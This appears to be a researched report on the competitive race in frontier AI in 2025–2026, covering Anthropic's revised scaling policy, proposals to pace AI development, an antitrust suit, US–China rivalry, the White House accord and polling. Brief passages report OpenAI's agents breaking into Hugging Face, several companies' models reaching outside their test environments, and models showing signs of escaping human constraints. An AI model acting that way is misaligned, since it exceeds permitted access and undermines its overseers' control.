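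Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

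Anthropic argued in the policy that a pause by one developer may not reduce the overall danger, because that danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule before any pause had made it lose its position, because it expected pausing to conflict with competing.

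A table in an appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still makes commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two rows cover "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
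| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

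The appendix does not list the last situation, which is what remains when the others do not apply, but it is the one a race is most likely to produce. The first commitment resembles the leader's choice in the 2013 model, where a team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic also warns that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, keeps the argument about competitors but changes how the company measures "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

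Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Another weakness of the argument against pausing alone is that it assumes Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Any company that believes this about itself can use the same argument to keep going.

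In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies a decision partly by the risks that other companies' models already create, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These commitments make Anthropic's reasoning easier to check, but they do not require it to hold back a model.

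This is the best-documented case of a company dropping a safety promise because of competition. It is harder to say whether dropping it raised risk, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once a pause became expensive.

### The race to the top

Anthropic says its success makes the whole industry safer. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explains how in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and responsible practices attract talented staff. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

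Amodei did not name the practices or companies involved, so outsiders cannot check the hiring story. There is some public evidence of companies copying each other's safety measures. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, but the British government had also asked companies for such policies before the Bletchley summit. In a clearer example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

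The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei admits. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, Anthropic leads others to race too. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so copying them would not make up for the extra speed. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works to some extent from second place, so it does not require Anthropic to lead. Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts recruits.

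On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". They objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the statement, also cited the dropped promise to pause, and had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor. Neither the signers' differences nor this tie to a competitor refutes the criticism. Anthropic has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, a C+, but could still fall short of an absolute standard of safety.

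Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is evidence in the company's favor. Citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published that June by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On June 9 Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

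Anthropic was in a close race, yet it withheld a valuable product from most customers for about two months and used part of that time to prepare protections. It probably lost less by waiting than a company trying to catch up would have, because its model was well ahead of the trend. The restriction applied to the model's release and did not slow Anthropic's development of later models.

### From promises to pacing

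In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. More than 1,100 people had signed when the statement appeared, and the number later reached 1,386. The signers included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

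The 2023 pause letter had made a similar claim, but these signers included people who decide what their companies train, which makes the statement good evidence that the pressure exists. It is weaker evidence that the pressure had led to a particular cut in safety, since it mentions none. The signers also did not ask any company to slow down yet.

OpenAI did so the following month. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Constantin, it halted one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. It also required closer monitoring of its most capable models during training, which adds about 20% to the computing needed.

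On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable group of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had in July could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed embedded evaluators at each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

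Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that the shift toward safety would have a downside. All four leaders endorsed slowing down, but they had not agreed on how much to slow down or who would measure it.

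Amodei's second essay, on November 30, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies may advance. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

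The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the project's model suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Much of the progress is not lost because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day waiting period, Lifland estimated, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

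These estimates come from a forecasting model, are highly uncertain, and measure only time. If Anthropic secures its next model better, the delay has some value even if capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The delay also goes beyond what the appendix on competitors required, since rivals were close. Anthropic had argued in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but nine months later it judged that a short pause was worth the downsides.

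### Is the race inevitable?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged the idea that nobody can slow AI in a December 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. Grace listed technologies that people had restricted despite their possible benefits, such as human cloning, and noted that early genetic engineers had organized a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Grace also questioned the comparison with a standard arms race, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If powerful AI is likely to kill everyone, including its builders, winning has no value. Between these extremes, a developer should race only if its AI would be safer than its rival's by enough to justify the danger added by speed.

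Scott Alexander, a blogger, had set out the opposing case a few months earlier in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He argued that the leading companies at the time employed people who took safety seriously, so slowing them might hand the lead to less careful companies. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) added that if developers wait while chips improve, progress may be more sudden when they resume, so an earlier start could allow a slower and safer transition. Amodei argues that models in 2023 were too weak for a pause then to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

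The slowdowns of 2026 support part of Grace's argument. Two leading companies delayed training although no law or binding agreement required it, so competition does not determine every decision. But the known delays lasted weeks, and the companies' leaders say a slowdown long enough to matter would need their rivals to join. That raises the question of whether the companies may legally agree to one.

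### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

US antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, but section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a court could see a coordinated pause as a limit on output and therefore as illegal per se.

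The Lawfare analysis discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how strongly the companies bind themselves to take part.

On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed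 that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. To win, they will have to show that the companies actually made an agreement, not just that they supported the same idea in public.

Anthropic had already urged regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Proposals in Lawfare include legal safe harbors and guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stating that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

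In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. These letters would not block private lawsuits like the one filed in September. One expert pointed to a 1978 case that closely resembles the AI debate, in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe work. A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

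### Whose interests would pacing serve?

Some critics share Marc Andreessen's suspicion that the leading companies want rules that protect their position. Berkowitz reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market.

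An agreed slowdown could benefit the leading companies by preserving their advantage and saving them money, and large companies can more easily afford costly tests. OpenAI's leaders themselves wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Anthropic's training delay partly answers Sacks's challenge, though the delay amounts to only a few days of progress. Some of Amodei's other positions fit the accusation poorly. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new rules. A company seeking protection would usually ask for the opposite. The effect on competition will depend on which rules become law. A cap on the speed of the most advanced research would limit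 Anthropic and OpenAI first, while restrictions on open models would mainly affect their cheaper competitors.

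## Rivalry between nations: the race with China and its effect on safety rules, 2024 to 2026

A US law could make every American developer slow down together, but it would not bind developers in China. American officials have used this point to argue against pauses, binding federal rules and state laws.

### What the United States dropped, blocked or refused

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, the administration told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider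 a state's AI laws when awarding money. But it also called for more research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models.

| Date | Rule | What happened | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California bill requiring safety plans for the largest models | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it | It judged models by size and cost, even if their uses carried little risk |
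| January 2025 | Federal order on reporting safety tests | Trump revoked it | It hindered innovation and American leadership |
| July 2025 | State AI laws | The House had voted to block them for ten years; the Senate refused, 99 to 1 | Supporters of the block said differing state laws would slow US companies and help China |
| December 2025 | State AI laws | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court | Differing state laws would hold back US companies in a race with adversaries |
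| September 2026 | Proposals for a pause | The administration and the House speaker rejected them | China would not pause |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main spokesman for the last of these reasons. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). At an event hosted by the news site Breitbart on September 8, he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument a week later and said AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the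 Frontier*).

Bessent's argument depends on a prediction that China would keep developing AI whatever the United States did. It is an argument against the United States pausing alone, and it does not apply to a slowdown that binds both countries.

There is good evidence that rivalry with China influenced these decisions, but it was not the only motive. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order partly because it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", so Trump might have revoked it even without a foreign competitor. The administration has also been inconsistent about China. In December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would approve exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to Chinese buyers. Selling China better chips is hard to justify if staying ahead of it matters more than anything else. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration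 may be right* defended the decision on the ground that AI progress had plateaued. That defense no longer works, because by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

The argument has also failed to persuade many politicians. Almost the whole Senate voted to leave state laws alone, and in September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) that safety rules affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain". This seems right for rules about reports and tests, which cost little compared with training a frontier model, but not for a pause of a year or more.

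### Would a lead make America safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential case for staying ahead in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected AI to automate AI research by about 2027 and reach superintelligence soon afterwards, which would give the country that had it a decisive military advantage. He also thought the transition would be dangerous, because researchers would have very little time to learn to control systems much more capable than themselves. A lead of a year or two, unlike one of two months, would allow a country to slow down at the critical moment. He therefore wanted the government to protect AI laboratories from espionage, since a spy who stole a finished model could erase the lead overnight.

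The 2013 model supports part of this argument, because a leader that knows it is well ahead takes more care. But in that model the leader gets its advantage by luck, whereas a country has to build its lead, and building it quickly brings the dangerous period closer. When that period arrived, the government would also have to be willing to let its lead shrink in order to take more care, which may be difficult for officials who say that falling behind is the worst possible outcome.

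In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, instead expected rivals to prevent any country from getting that far ahead. If one state seemed close to dominance, or to losing control of its AI, others could sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centers. This threat should deter every state from making the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and advised against a secret American crash program.

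Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognize. A government would find it much harder to tell whether a rival's training run was meant for an ordinary product or a bid for dominance, so it might strike too early or notice the threat too late. Sabotage might also just delay a project, since the attacked country would keep its researchers and ideas.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, questions whether there is a race to superintelligence at all. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing superintelligence, and that Beijing was more interested in applying AI throughout the economy. If Americans speed up because they believe China has a superintelligence project, China may start one in response. A China specialist on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* likewise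 said that the focus on superintelligence was American and that China's approach was "quite different".

Statements from Chinese companies have since made this harder to maintain. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reported that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but mostly do not expect something far beyond it. These companies' ambitions do not show that the Chinese state plans to reach superintelligence first.

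The AI Futures Project accepts that the race is real but thinks the United States cannot win it safely. Lifland says the project believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The project therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

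The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long safety research will take. A country with a modest lead might be able to take the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Neither side can prove its estimate. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND responded to this uncertainty with a strategy of keeping options open, which includes developing technology to verify a future agreement. Verification technology would be useful under either estimate, because neither government is likely to slow down for long on trust alone.

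### What Chinese officials, companies and scientists have said

China has aimed since 2017 to become the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. Its officials say they give equal weight to development and governance, and Zhou Li repeats this position in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026). Zhou also describes fierce competition and a shrinking American lead. Kimi K3, a model the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came fourth of 189 models in one independent ranking. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu let anyone download their leading models, which Zhou presents as a challenge to American companies that charge for access.

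Some Chinese scientists have supported strict limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments covering testing and transparency. Chinese companies' low grades in the AI Safety Index suggest that outsiders can see few results so far.

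In an angry editorial, the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times called Amodei's first essay on pacing a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI (The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026)). It also argued that shutting China out of global innovation would make loss of control more likely (Anadolu Ajansı's *China Sees Proposal to Slow AI as a "Cold War Tactic"*). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was more restrained, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)).

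The accusation has some basis in what Amodei wrote. His essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Because Amodei left coordination with authoritarian governments until last, a Chinese reader could reasonably see a plan to slow China first and negotiate afterwards. In Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), a Global Times article, Chinese experts went further and claimed that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Their claim overlooks the researchers and employees who asked for an international effort. Writing for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that Anthropic's warning deserved attention but should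 not become an excuse to escalate the rivalry.

Chinese officials have not dismissed the danger. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026). Zhong criticized America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. The article also described strict European regulation as bad for innovation, and insisted that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI.

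The journal itself published a stronger warning on November 16, in Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans don't expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so its editors were evidently comfortable with it.

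The essay does not call for a slowdown, and some readers take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Qing blames unnamed countries for reducing trust and obstructing cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment through repeated export controls and exclusive blocs. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be a realistic way to build trust, but it would postpone work on the danger that Qing considers most alarming.

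### The White House accord

The Trump administration's main response to the alarm of September 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the four layers of controls and audits that companies should set up:

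- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

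The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audits, and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. It mentions that laws might be sensible later. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

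Gan's prediction that the accord would not slow the race follows almost directly from the model's design, because the accord does not limit each lab's spending on capability research. Gan's results on audits are more informative. If audits made safety research more productive, labs would lose 26 to 34% of the improvement by racing faster. If a single lab kept a promise to slow down, its two rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for every lab would achieve. Turning the four layers into law would make them enforceable but would still let each company choose its own speed.

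The accord could help most by improving how well auditors find problems, which Gan did not model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments, and a competent auditor might have noticed the weaknesses earlier. But all six signers are American companies, so the accord does not address competition from China, which officials give as their reason for avoiding stricter rules.

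### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Eight days after saying that China would not pause, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with it (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). After the September talks, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In prepared remarks in November, Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) noted that the arrangement included no commitment to slow down.

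Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Both statements are American officials' accounts of the talks. China's short published record says the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the military agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. By comparison, in November 2024 the White House put in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

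The incident channel may be the most useful result of the talks, because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. That mistake would be more dangerous if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory is right. The talks also weaken the claim that cooperation with China is impossible. But neither country has promised to delay a model or let the other inspect its laboratories, so they have made very little progress toward the agreement that the AI Futures Project considers necessary.

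### Europe

The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024, and later postponed part of it. It moved the start of the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and education, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also described the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive.

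The delay did not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and include risk assessments for the most powerful models. Europe therefore loosened its timetable mainly for companies that use AI in sensitive areas, and much less for frontier developers.

There is little evidence that the AI Act caused Europe's weak position. Zhou notes that only 13% of EU businesses use AI and mentions industry complaints about compliance costs. Eurostat also reported 13% for 2024, and about 20% for 2025. Both figures are from before the Act's high-risk duties would have applied, although companies may have held back in anticipation. Zhou also points to Europe's dependence on American capital and Nvidia's chips, which predates the Act.

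### What Americans say they want

Americans have generally preferred safety to speed when pollsters offered them the choice, but the wording of the questions makes a difference.

| Pollster, dates and sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September 29 to October 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% wanted fast development with little regulation |
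| Gallup, April 25 to May 5, 2025; 3,128 adults | Keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for keeping rules; 9% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute, late June 2024; 1,040 adults | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans for the careful approach |

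The 2024 poll comes closest to a question about racing other countries, but its description of the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries made caution sound like a way to defend the country. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute also campaign for stricter rules. Gallup's result is harder to attribute to its sponsor, because its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China. But Gallup mentioned slower development in its question without asking people to imagine China taking the lead as a result. These polls are good evidence that Americans will accept some delay for safety, but they do not show how many would still accept it if they believed Bessent's prediction.
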